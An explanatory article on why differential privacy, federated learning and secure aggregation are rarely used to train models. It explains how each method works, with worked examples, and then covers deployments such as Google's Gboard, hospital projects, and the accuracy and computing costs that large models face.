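# Why privacy-preserving machine learning is rarely deployed

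## Differential privacy, federated learning and secure aggregation: how they work

Privacy-preserving machine learning trains models on people's data using methods that limit what anyone can find out about a single person. Differential privacy (DP) mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. Federated learning (FL) leaves the data on people's phones, or inside hospitals and banks, and collects only changes to the model. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets a server see the sum of many such changes but none of the individual ones. The standard example for all three is a phone keyboard that predicts the next word, which improves by training on what millions of people type, including passwords and private messages.

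These techniques are old by the standards of machine learning. DP was defined in 2006, and FL got its name in 2016, the same year that researchers at Google published a secure aggregation protocol suitable for phones. NIST, the US standards agency, describes DP as "a relatively mature technology". Yet few organisations train models this way. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues at Google, 2023) called attempts to apply DP to complex real-world models "few and far between". *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) reported that people were still struggling to put DP into practice almost two decades after its introduction. Explanations for this differ, and much of the disagreement is about what exactly each technique protects, and from whom.

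### Differential privacy

Exact statistics can reveal information about one person. Suppose a hospital reports that ten patients stayed an average of five days. One patient then withdraws from the dataset, and the hospital reports that the other nine stayed an average of four days. The totals are 50 and 36 days, so the missing patient stayed 14 days. Differential privacy (DP) prevents this kind of subtraction by adding enough random noise to the answer that the published figure would have looked much the same with or without that patient.

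"Much the same" has a precise meaning. A randomised computation $A$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The inequality has to hold in both directions, since either dataset can take the place of $D$. Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) measures how strong the guarantee is, and smaller means stronger. When delta ($\delta$) is zero, an epsilon of 0 makes the two probabilities equal, so the output cannot depend on the data. This protects everyone but makes the output useless. At epsilon 1, any given output is at most about 2.7 times as likely with a person's record as without it. At epsilon 8, the factor is almost 3,000.

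The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, illustrates the definition with a survey on illegal drug use. Each participant secretly flips a coin. On heads they tell the truth; on tails they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user therefore answers yes 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so epsilon is about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). A single yes is weak evidence that the person uses drugs, but the survey can still estimate the overall rate. If 400 of 1,000 people answer yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second coin flip. That leaves about 150 yeses among roughly 500 truthful answers, so an estimated 30% of participants use drugs.

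Epsilon is easier to judge as a limit on what an observer can come to believe. Take an observer who wants to know whether a certain person is in the data, and who already knows every other record. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds after seeing the output are the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition, and DP caps that ratio at $e^{\varepsilon}$. An observer who starts at 50% has odds of one to one and can therefore end at no more than

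$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\varepsilon}}.$$

An observer who starts out 50% confident can reach about 73% confidence at epsilon 1, 88% at epsilon 2 and 99.97% at epsilon 8. One who starts at 1% can reach 2.7% at epsilon 1 and about 97% at epsilon 8.

These figures are upper limits. Bernau, Keller and colleagues (2021) derived such limits for neural networks in *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning*, assuming an observer who knows all the data but one record and sees every update during training. They proved that whatever protects against this observer also protects against weaker ones. A limit of 99.97% guarantees almost no protection by itself, but real attackers are usually weaker than this observer, so it does not follow that any of them could get near it.

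The acceptable epsilon depends on the task. Ponomareva and colleagues report that it is usually below 1 for simple database statistics, while values up to 10 are accepted in deep learning. Khavkin and Toch list an epsilon of 4.79 for next-word prediction in Google's English keyboard. At that value, an observer who starts out 50% sure that a person's data was used could become 99.2% sure. They also list an epsilon of 1 for the software that picks key photos on Apple's phones.

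Delta is an allowance for failure, and it has to be tiny. A program that publishes each record in full with probability delta, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with epsilon at zero. On a million records, with delta at one in 100,000, it would expose ten people on average. Khavkin and Toch report a common rule of thumb that keeps delta below $1/n^2$ for a dataset of $n$ records. Ponomareva and colleagues distinguish "catastrophic" failure, where data are exposed, from "graceful" failure, where the stated epsilon does not hold but a somewhat larger one does. The bell-curve (Gaussian) noise used in most DP training fails gracefully.

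The definition also depends on what counts as "one record", a choice called the privacy unit. The unit can be a single training example (such as one text message), one user's data for a day, or everything one user ever contributed. If a person has 20 messages in a dataset and the guarantee is epsilon 0.5 per message, the limit for the person is 20 times that, or 10. The public therefore learns little from a published epsilon if the company doesn't state the privacy unit.

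Epsilons add up similarly across releases. If two computations on the same data each have epsilon 1 and use independent noise, publishing both results gives a total epsilon of 2, because the two probability ratios multiply. Epsilon is also called the privacy budget because each use of the data uses up some of it. Training a neural network uses the data thousands of times, so under simple addition the total would exceed any sensible budget long before the model was any good.

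### DP-SGD: adding the noise during training

A neural network is a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error, and calculates how changing each weight would change the error. The resulting list is the gradient, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reduces the error by taking many small steps against it. In general, nobody has a tight bound on how far one example can move the finished weights, so noise added only after training would have to be sized for the worst case, which would destroy the model.

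Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, therefore put the protection inside each step of training. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, has become the standard method. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random group of examples. Each of the $N$ examples gets in with probability $L/N$, so that the group has about $L$ members.
2. Compute the gradient separately for each example in the group.
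3. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a threshold $C$, shrink it to length $C$. With $C = 1$, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The gradient (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add to every entry of the sum a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise.
5. Divide by $L$ to get a noisy average, and move the weights one small step against it.

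Clipping limits how much any one example can change the average gradient, so that a fixed amount of noise can hide its contribution. Ordinary training often clips gradients too, for stability, but there it is usually enough to clip the average. Here each example's gradient must be clipped separately, because a single very large one could otherwise outweigh the noise. With 60,000 examples, groups of 600, $C = 1$ and $\sigma = 4$, one example can shift the average by at most 1/600, while the noise on every weight has a standard deviation of 4/600. The noise therefore hides what is peculiar to one example, but patterns shared by the 600 add up and remain detectable. The noise also hides some of what the network should learn, which reduces accuracy.

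During training, a separate procedure called the privacy accountant keeps a running total of the privacy budget used. For any output of a step, the privacy loss is the logarithm of how much likelier that output was with a given example than without it. This loss varies with the random noise, and over thousands of steps large losses are rare. Simple addition ignores this and counts every step at its maximum loss. The "moments accountant" of Abadi and colleagues, which is much of their paper's contribution, bounds the distribution of the loss through its log moments. These can be added from step to step, and the total is converted into an epsilon for a chosen delta. The method also accounts for the random sampling of examples, since an example left out of a step loses no privacy in that step. The total epsilon then grows with the square root of the number of steps.

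For groups of 1% of the data, $\sigma = 4$, a delta of one in 100,000 and 10,000 steps, the best earlier method of accounting gave an epsilon of about 9.34, while the moments accountant gives about 1.26. Leaving delta aside, this lowers the ceiling for the 50% observer from 99.99% to 78%. The noise and the trained model are the same in both cases, and the improvement comes only from a better proof. An epsilon is therefore a proven upper bound on the loss, and the true loss may be lower.

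Abadi and colleagues assumed a strong opponent who has the finished weights, knows exactly how the training ran, and may even control the rest of the training data. The guarantee does not protect the data from whoever runs the training, because the training software needs the examples to compute and clip a gradient for each one. This arrangement, called central DP, requires people to trust the company or agency that collects their data. Desfontaines points out that it also keeps all the data in one place, where a hacker could take it.

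The alternative is local DP, in which each person's device adds noise before anything leaves it, as the coin-flippers did. Nobody has to trust the collector, but the total is much noisier. If a million people each add enough noise to hide themselves, the total contains a thousand times (the square root of a million) as much noise as a trusted collector would have had to add. Apple could use local DP to estimate how popular emojis are, but NIST notes that the results are useful only for the most popular ones, and that machine learning typically doesn't use it. One exception is Snap, the company behind Snapchat, which trained a spam classifier this way using up to a billion reports.

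### Federated learning

Federated learning lets many devices or organisations train a shared model while the raw data stay with them, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025). *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the basic algorithm, federated averaging.

A round of federated learning on phones begins when the server picks a random set of phones that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so that their owners notice nothing. It sends each phone the current weights and a training program. Each phone trains the model on its own data, usually in several passes, and sends back the resulting weights. The server then averages them, counting each phone in proportion to its number of examples. If one weight starts at 1.0, a phone with 100 examples returns 1.2 and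 a phone with 300 returns 0.8, the new value is a quarter of 1.2 plus three quarters of 0.8, which is 0.9. The next round then begins with different phones.

Each phone makes several passes over its data before uploading because its processor is fast and its data are few, but its upload link is slow. McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 this way, compared with sending a gradient after every step. They also found that averaging can fail. When they trained two digit-recognition networks from different random starting weights, on 600 images each, the average of the two was a bad model. When both networks started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging matches the second case, because every phone starts each round with the same weights.

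Cross-device federated learning, the kind that runs on phones, typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round, 500 to 10,000 rounds, and one to ten days of training, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). Each phone will probably take part only once, and the operator should expect 5% or more of the phones in any round to drop out.

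Cross-silo FL has the same structure as FL across phones but almost none of the same constraints. Between two and 100 organisations take part, such as hospitals or banks that want a joint model but are not allowed to pool their records. They are nearly always online, know who the others are, and can join every round. Unlike phones, they may also hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a shop in the same city might. The partners then have to exchange intermediate results of the calculation instead of model weights. Battery life and wi-fi therefore seldom hold back a cross-silo project, and evidence about one kind of FL applies poorly to the other.

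Federated learning keeps data on the device, which reduces what is sent, but Avent and colleagues state that its plain form offers no formal privacy guarantee. McMahan and colleagues, who introduced the method, wrote that it still requires some trust in the server because updates can reveal what a user typed. In a simple language model, certain weights belong to particular words and change only when the user has typed those words, so the server could work out the user's vocabulary from the update.

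### Secure aggregation

Federated averaging uses only the weighted total of the phones' updates, and secure aggregation takes advantage of this. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the protocol that made secure aggregation practical for phones. Three devices are enough to show how it works.

Device A holds the number 5, B holds 7 and C holds 3. Every pair shares a random number that the server does not have: 10 for A and B, 4 for A and C, 6 for B and C. In each pair, the device that comes first in the alphabet adds the shared number and the other subtracts it.

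- A sends 5 + 10 + 4 = 19.
- B sends 7 − 10 + 6 = 3.
- C sends 3 − 4 − 6 = −7.

The server adds 19, 3 and −7 and gets 15, the same as 5 + 7 + 3, because each shared number was added once and subtracted once. In the real protocol, the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like a clock, and the masks are uniformly random over the whole range, so a masked value by itself looks random. If the limit were 100, C would send 93 instead of −7, and the sum of 115 would wrap around to 15.

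A real update has perhaps a million entries, and each mask must be just as long. Sending such masks between all pairs of phones would take far too much traffic. Instead, each phone publishes a public key through the server and keeps a secret key. Using a standard method called Diffie–Hellman key agreement, two phones each combine their own secret key with the other's public key and get the same short number, which the server cannot compute. Both phones feed that number into the same random-number generator to produce the same long mask.

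Phones often go offline, and then the masks no longer cancel. Suppose B drops out after the keys are in place but before it sends anything. The server has 19 and −7, which sum to 12, although A and C hold only 8 between them. The extra 4 comes from A's +10 and C's −6, the masks that B's value would have cancelled. The server could request the numbers A and C shared with B, but either phone might drop out before replying, and the server would then have to recover that phone's masks too. Bonawitz and colleagues solved this with secret sharing. Early in the protocol, every phone splits its secret key into pieces and sends one, encrypted, to each of the other phones. Any sufficiently large group of pieces can rebuild the key, while a smaller group reveals nothing about it. The server uses the survivors' pieces to rebuild B's key, calculates the 10 and 6, and corrects the sum from 12 to 8.

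That repair can expose the private number of a phone that was only slow. If B's 3 arrives after the server has rebuilt its key, the server can remove the masks (3 + 10 − 6 = 7) and learn B's number. A dishonest operator could do the same by pretending that B had dropped out. So each phone also adds a second mask and distributes pieces of it to the others. If B's second mask is 20, it sends 23. For any phone, the others release either the pieces of its secret key (if it dropped out) or the pieces of its second mask (if it stayed), but never both. An operator who rebuilds B's key and then receives the late 23 can recover only 27, which is 7 plus the unknown 20.

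The share of phones that must cooperate depends on how badly the server's operator might behave. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), the earlier short version of the work, sets the threshold above half of the phones if the operator is curious but follows the protocol, at two thirds if the operator lies about dropouts, and at four fifths if the operator can also read the memory of some phones. Phones cannot independently check each other's identity, so an operator who impersonates them during the initial key exchange can defeat the scheme unless an outside party vouches for the keys.

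This secure aggregation protocol adds a modest amount of traffic, using 1.73 times as much data as an unprotected upload for 1,024 phones and about a million 16-bit values. Each phone's work grows in proportion to the number of phones. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* presents a later protocol that cuts that growth sharply.

Secure aggregation hides each phone's contribution but not the total. If someone in the group typed a rare word, the server can still find that out, though not who typed it, and a model trained on exact sums can memorise whatever an ordinary model can. Distributed DP addresses this by combining secure aggregation with differential privacy. Each phone adds a little noise to its update before masking it. That noise is too little to hide the phone's data alone, but the sum carries as much noise as a trusted party would have added.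 Trusted hardware, which runs code in a sealed area that even the machine's operator cannot read, can do the summing instead of the cryptography, but people then have to trust the hardware.

### What each technique leaves exposed

Avent and colleagues advise anyone planning such a system to consider separately the people who control a participating device, the server operator, the engineers who handle intermediate models, and everyone else. The last group may include the owners of hundreds of millions of phones that receive the finished model, any of whom can try to extract its weights.

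| Technique | What it hides | From whom | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD on collected data | Whether any one record or person was in the data, up to the limit that epsilon sets | Anyone who sees the model | The raw data, to the party that trains |
| FL alone | The raw data | The server and the other participants | Each update, to the server; whatever the model gives away, to everyone who has it. No formal guarantee |
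| FL with secure aggregation | Each individual update | The server | The sum of the updates, and whatever the model gives away |
| FL with secure aggregation and noise on each device | Any one person's contribution, up to the limit that epsilon sets | The server and anyone who sees the model | Whatever epsilon allows, and more if too many devices cheat or leave out their noise |

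## Where the techniques are in use today

Many organisations use differential privacy, but mostly to publish statistics. Few are known to train models with it. The fullest count comes from Khavkin and Toch, who searched Google Scholar and the ACM Digital Library. They also searched company research blogs and two personal blogs, because some companies announce differentially private products without publishing a paper. They kept 140 of 307 sources. In their abstract, they describe all 140 as commercial and governmental implementations, but only 42 document real deployments, 32 by companies and ten by governments or non-profits. Of the rest, 81 are academic papers and 17 are background reading.

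Khavkin and Toch's table of differential privacy deployments has 43 entries. Google, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn account for 29 of them. Most entries are counts of some kind, such as how many people visit each Wikipedia page, how far people travelled during the pandemic, or which companies are hiring. Khavkin and Toch label seven entries "predictive modelling", but four of those only collect counts that feed a keyboard or search feature, such as the most popular emojis or the words missing from a dictionary. In the other three, a company trained a model on its users' data: Google's next-word prediction, Google's text selection on Android, and Microsoft's suggested replies in Office. Khavkin and Toch write that modern applications use differential privacy predominantly to train models, but their table contradicts this.

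The table leaves out Snap's spam classifier and Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard, and it cannot include companies that train with DP without disclosing it. The true number of protected models is therefore higher than three, but nobody knows by how much.

The 43 entries make disclosure look better than it is. Of those entries, 39 include an epsilon and 37 include both an epsilon and a privacy unit. But Khavkin and Toch discarded 34 sources on applications because the descriptions were not detailed enough, and they had to deduce some of the privacy units from the surrounding text. A quarter of the companies gave no reason for their choice of epsilon, and 29% said they had weighed accuracy against privacy. Microsoft, unusually, has a fixed policy for machine learning, which limits each user's epsilon to 4 over six months.

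### Why published epsilons cannot be ranked

The median epsilon was 0.1 in academic papers, 2.7 in companies and 5.8 in governments and non-profits. An observer who starts out 50% sure that someone is in the data could end up at most 52.5%, 94% and 99.7% sure respectively. Where data collection is continuous, Khavkin and Toch converted epsilon to a daily figure. A daily 2.7 comes to 81 over a 30-day month by simple addition, while a census table uses its privacy budget once. The lower median for companies therefore doesn't show that they protect people better than governments do.

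The same product can have two correct epsilons, depending on what they cover. Apple collects new words that people type on its QuickType keyboard. Khavkin and Toch list this at epsilon 8, Apple's figure for a single typing event. Damien Desfontaines, who keeps *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, gives 16 because he counts per user per day, and a phone can send two events a day. LinkedIn lets marketers query data about its members at an epsilon of 0.15 per query, with a monthly limit of 34.9 for each analyst.

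Datasets with the same epsilon can also protect people differently. The Wikimedia Foundation published its older statistics on page views with an epsilon of 1. The privacy unit is 300 page views a day for 2015 to early 2017, and 30 for the six years after that. For someone who viewed 300 pages in one day, the limit on privacy loss is therefore 1 in the first period and 10 in the second.

The reported epsilon also depends on delta and on what an observer is assumed to see. Google reports an epsilon of 0.994 for its best-protected keyboard models, while Desfontaines reports 0.69 for the same underlying budget, because he uses a delta of one in 100,000 and Google uses one in ten billion. When Google looks for new words to add to the keyboard's dictionary, each phone adds enough noise for an epsilon of 10 per word against someone who sees that phone's report. Against someone who sees only the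 pooled total from many phones, the epsilon is 0.32.

### Gboard, the leading case of protected training

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, is the best-documented product that trains on private data with privacy protections. Google first tried federated learning on it in 2017, but for several years the models had no differential privacy guarantee. According to *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024), Google began adding noise in 2020 to stop the model for Spanish in Spain from memorising what people typed. In 2022 that model became the first production neural network trained directly on user data with an announced formal guarantee, an epsilon of 8.9.

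Google used DP-FTRL instead of DP-SGD to train models on phones. The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes that each step draws its examples at random, but the server cannot control which phones are available. DP-FTRL does not need random sampling. It makes the noise in one round depend on the noise in earlier rounds, so that some of it cancels out as the updates accumulate. It also needs a limit on how often each phone takes part.

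A typical model starts from public web text. Phones then train it further on what their owners type and clip each update to a maximum size, and the server adds the noise. About 6,500 phones contribute to a round. For Portuguese in Brazil, Google raised this to more than 12,000 phones and allowed each phone to take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds over 14 days. These changes, together with a newer version of the algorithm, lowered epsilon to 0.994. In Spain, where fewer people use the keyboard, the newer algorithm lowered it only to 3.42, because a strong guarantee is easier to reach with a very large number of users.

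By February 2024 Google had launched more than 30 Gboard language models trained with both federated learning (FL) and differential privacy (DP), in at least seven languages and 15 countries, with epsilons between 0.994 and 13.69. Older models trained with FL alone were still in use. A year and a half later Google had replaced the older models, and every production Gboard language model trained on user data had a DP guarantee (Xu and Zhang, 2025, *Synthetic and federated*).

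Each guarantee covered everything one phone contributed to one model, so a person lost some privacy with each model their phone helped to train. The guarantees did not protect users from Google itself, and in February 2024 Google used secure aggregation for only two of the models, Spanish in Spain and English in the United States.

Google has since rebuilt the system. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it instead of training on it themselves. Only programs named in advance can decrypt the data, inside trusted hardware on Google's servers. Google publishes those programs in a public log, so outsiders can check how they add noise, which was impossible with the old server. By the usual definition this is no longer federated learning, because the data leaves the phone.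 In 2024, Google's engineers proposed a broader definition based on people's control over their data and over the programs that may use it.

The change made phones much easier to work with. Under the old system, a Japanese model trained for 38 days, and 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of them. Daly and colleagues then compared an English model from the new system with the one in production, in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed was the same, and the new model took three weeks to train instead of two months.

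They also report a privacy budget about a third as large (0.215 against 0.641), measured on a different scale from epsilon. At Google's usual delta, the standard conversion formula gives epsilons of about 4.7 and 8.3, a reduction of less than half. Under the new model, an observer who started out 50% sure could still become about 99% sure.

The largest model Google has trained on the new system has ten million weights, which is tiny for a language model. Gboard also has a large language model for proofreading, but Google does not train it directly on what people type. Instead, other language models generate artificial messages, and a small model trained with FL and DP helps estimate which ones most resemble real typing. Google then trains the proofreading model on the artificial messages, counting the more realistic ones more heavily, so private data affect it only through the small model.

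### Apple, Microsoft and the leading AI labs

Nearly all of Apple's documented uses of DP are counts for which phones add noise before sending their data. These counts cover popular emojis, new words, search suggestions, types of health data, and websites that drain the battery or play videos with sound. In 2023 Apple added a count of the places where people often take photos, which helps the Photos app choose key pictures. Apple also uses federated learning to train models for personalised speech recognition in Siri and for the QuickType keyboard, according to Daly and colleagues.

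Google has also used FL to recognise the phrase "Hey Google", suggest replies in Google Messages and predict which text a user wants to select, according to Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022). The text-selection model also used DP, but Desfontaines notes that Google gave its epsilon as "in the hundreds". A guarantee that weak sets no useful limit on what an observer could learn, so any real protection has to come from something else, such as the secure aggregation of updates.

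Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard also uses protected models. Microsoft had trained SwiftKey only on typing data from 2018 or earlier because of privacy rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. With DP it could use newer data, and it updated the models for a number of regions. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test of a newer type of model on live users. The model takes up about 6 MB and was trained on text from up to 6.8 million people with a target epsilon of 14. Microsoft collects the typing data, so this is DP without FL. At epsilon 14 the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing. The observer who starts out 50% sure could become more than 99.9999% sure.

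None of the 43 deployments in Khavkin and Toch's table is a general-purpose model of the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Google has released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights trained with DP from the start, but it is an open model separate from Gemini. Because the survey covers only what companies disclose publicly, the absence of the leading labs doesn't prove that they train without DP.

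### Hospitals and banks

Cross-silo federated learning has produced many studies but few real-world deployments. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 107 health-care studies, of which only ten reported real-world deployment across clinical sites. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) reports a similar share, with six real-world distributed projects among 68. Only seven of the 68 used differential privacy.

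Many of the other studies simulate FL, for example by splitting one dataset and treating each part as a separate hospital. The review *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* covers 22 studies. Nine used real data from several sites, eight relied mainly on simulation, and five fell in between. Only six tested the model on outside data, such as data from a site that had not taken part in training.

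None of these reviews counts the models that doctors routinely use. A study can report real-world deployment because several hospitals trained a model together, even if no one later used it on patients. Probably no more than one in ten of the published projects are therefore in routine use. Commercial platforms publish much less, so some routine use may be missing from the published record.

Garcia-Dias and colleagues also show that the size of a network can easily mislead readers about how much federated learning it has done. The German network RACOON has installed its software at all 38 university hospitals, but its published federated training involved six of them and 582 lung scans. The Canadian platform CODA runs at eight hospitals with data on more than a million patients. It has used real data for statistics at three of them, but its demonstration of federated learning was a simulation.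 The clear exception is FeTS, a brain-tumour project that trained a model across 71 sites on 6,314 cases.

Garcia-Dias and colleagues also found that four of the eight main software packages for running federated learning (FL) are no longer viable open-source projects. They develop a competing platform, so they have a reason to stress the gaps in other people's work, and their own demonstration involved two sites and artificial X-rays. But their finding about abandoned software rests on public records of code changes, which anyone can check.

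Newer projects are still at an early stage. In October 2026, *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* described a system that Canada's Digital Health Discovery Platform was still developing to let researchers analyse records at several hospitals without moving them. The platform was also still testing the system's privacy protections with partners.

There is even less evidence for finance. Daly and colleagues mention a 2026 project that trained fraud detection on data held by several banks, but there seems to be no count of how many such projects exist or reach routine use.

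### Failure or slow diffusion

Protected training in live products is concentrated in a few very large technology companies, and mostly in small models that run on phones. Most other use of DP is for statistics, and most hospital projects stop at the research stage. Something may be holding the techniques back, or they may be spreading at the normal speed for a difficult technology. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025), which built a prototype register of 21 deployments, takes the more optimistic view that DP has seen "substantial adoption" over the past decade.

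Gboard's history supports the idea that these techniques are spreading slowly. Google invented federated averaging, employs many of the leading researchers and has an enormous number of users, yet it took about eight years to go from the first trial to using differential privacy in every Gboard language model that learns from user data. A company without those advantages could reasonably take longer. Progress has also continued throughout, with stronger privacy guarantees, faster training and adoption by at least one competing keyboard.

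The dates in Khavkin and Toch's table fit less well with the idea that the technology is in the early stages of spreading, when it should be gaining users faster each year. Twenty of the 43 deployments date from 2017 to 2020 and 21 from 2021 to 2024, so the number of new ones has been flat. The pandemic inflated the earlier figure, since several companies released data on movement and symptoms in 2020. The table also counts announcements regardless of size, so Gboard's dozens of language models appear as a single entry. Growth may therefore have been faster than these counts suggest, but the table shows no sign of rapid growth.

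Slow diffusion also explains the small number of users better than it explains why hospital networks are installed and then rarely used for training. The abandoned software is more ambiguous evidence, because some packages may have been dropped as a young field settled on fewer tools. Two surviving packages, Flower and NVIDIA's FLARE, are very active, and the developers of one abandoned package now direct users to Flower.

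## First explanation: they cost too much accuracy and computing

A model trained with DP usually performs worse than the same model trained without it, and the training takes more computing. These drawbacks are the obvious possible explanation for why protective training is rarely used. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) name both as obstacles to using DP on large models in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They work at Google, which has published more DP-trained models than any other company, so their complaint is unlikely to come from inexperience.

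The accuracy lost to noise is a problem for DP but hardly at all for the other two techniques. Secure aggregation adds no noise and only a modest amount of traffic. Only seven of the 68 cancer-imaging projects mentioned earlier used DP, so noise can't explain why so few of the others ran in real hospitals. If lost accuracy and extra computing are the main obstacle, they are an obstacle to training with a formal privacy guarantee, and they should matter most for the largest models.

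### Why noise hurts large models

DP-SGD adds a random number with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the summed gradients, where $C$ is the clipping limit and $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. Each number is small, but there is one for every weight in the model, so together they form a long vector. By the Pythagorean theorem, its length is about $\sigma C\sqrt{d}$ for a model with $d$ weights. After division by the batch size $B$, the noise in the average gradient has a length of about $\sigma C\sqrt{d}/B$.

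The real part of the average can't be longer than $C$, because none of the gradients in it is. The noise, measured against the longest gradient that could possibly be there, is therefore about

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{d}}{B}.$$

Google's VaultGemma has about a billion weights, a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 text sequences. The square root of a billion is about 31,600, so the ratio is 0.614 × 31,600 / 517,989, or about 0.04. With a batch of 1,000 and the same multiplier it would be about 19, and the noise would be 19 times as long as the longest possible gradient. (A smaller batch would permit a somewhat lower multiplier, since each sequence would enter fewer batches, but nowhere near 500 times lower.)

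The figure of 0.04 is optimistic in one respect, because gradients from different examples partly cancel and the true average is usually much shorter than $C$. On the other hand, most of the noise points in directions that have little to do with what the model is learning, and small steps limit the harm. *DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a step of size $\eta$ and noise of standard deviation $s$ on each of $d$ weights, the noise raises the expected error by at most $\beta\eta^2 d s^2/2$, where $\beta$ measures how sharply the error curves. Progress along the gradient is proportional to $\eta$, so halving the step halves the progress but quarters the bound on the harm. Many small steps can therefore overcome a lot of noise, but each one uses computing and some of the privacy budget.

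### The computing bill

The easiest way to reduce the ratio of noise to signal is to use a bigger batch, but big batches take a lot of computing resources, especially under DP, because of clipping. Ordinary training software adds up the gradients in a batch as it goes and stores only the running total, which has one number per model weight. DP-SGD needs the length of each example's gradient before clipping. If the software stored every example's gradient, a billion-weight model at four bytes per number would need 4 GB per example, or 256 GB for a batch of 64.

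Kunwar and Gupta (2026), in *Privacy Enhanced PEFT*, describe the usual remedy, called ghost clipping. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the gradient for a single word has a million entries, but each entry is the product of one of 1,000 input values and one of 1,000 error signals. The gradient's norm (its length as a vector) is therefore the norm of the inputs times the norm of the error signals, so the software can calculate it without writing out the million entries. It converts each example's norm into a scaling factor, then computes the batch's gradient with each example scaled down as needed. This saves most of the memory, but every kind of layer needs a separate derivation, and much of the paper is the derivation for one new kind.

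Training VaultGemma shows how much computing privacy can require at scale. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in the technical report *VaultGemma*, used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, each of which processed 64 rounds of four sequences before every update to the model. That makes room for 524,288 sequences per update, about 1% more than the expected batch. The extra room is needed because random sampling makes the batch size vary, and the software fills unused places with padding. The team also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) to make such large batches practical.

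Training the model took 100,000 steps, which works out to about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over a corpus of 13 trillion. That is about 53,000 tokens per weight, while the standard recommendation for ordinary training is 20. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the run took about 3 × 10²³ operations, enough to train an ordinary model of about 50 billion weights at 20 tokens per weight. Developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per weight, so the extra computing is less than this comparison implies, but it is still very large.

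### Why the scaling laws favour smaller models

A scaling law predicts how good a model will be from its size, its data and the computing used to train it. To work out such laws for DP, McKenna and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, in sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million weights. They trained each size at 18 levels of noise and once without noise, always with batches of 1,024, and recorded the error throughout training. They then calculated which combinations of batch size, dataset and epsilon would have produced each noise level. This assumes that the error depends on the noise relative to the batch size and not much on the batch size itself, which is reasonable when the privacy noise far outweighs the randomness of picking examples.

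These results make it possible to compare ways of using a fixed amount of computing. Training uses about $6 \cdot M \cdot B \cdot S \cdot T$ operations, where $M$ is the number of weights, $B$ the batch size, $S$ the sequence length and $T$ the number of steps. If a developer doubles the number of weights and keeps the computing, sequence length and number of steps the same, the batch size must halve. The noise ratio from above then becomes about 2.8 times as large, because the square root of the number of weights rises by a factor of 1.4 and the batch size falls by a factor of 2. Ordinary training has no such penalty, since within wide limits a small batch for many steps works as well as a large batch for few steps.

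Under differential privacy (DP), computing is better used for larger batches than for a larger model. For 10²² operations and data from 100 million people, McKenna and colleagues estimate that the best model has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion without DP.

Their results also show that more computing eventually stops helping. With 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, the error stops falling at around 10²⁰ operations, where the best model has 114 million weights. As the batch grows towards the size of the dataset, each person's data enters more of the steps, so the privacy accounting requires more noise. To reduce the error further, the developer needs more people or a larger epsilon. Increasing only computing, people or epsilon helps less and less, while increasing computing together with either of the others keeps reducing the noise.

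Weakening the privacy guarantee doesn't restore ordinary training conditions. Even at an epsilon of 1,000, which provides no meaningful privacy guarantee, the best ratio of tokens to weights behaved more like it does at an epsilon of 1 than like it does without noise. A company may therefore not be able to keep most of its ordinary training process by accepting a weak guarantee.

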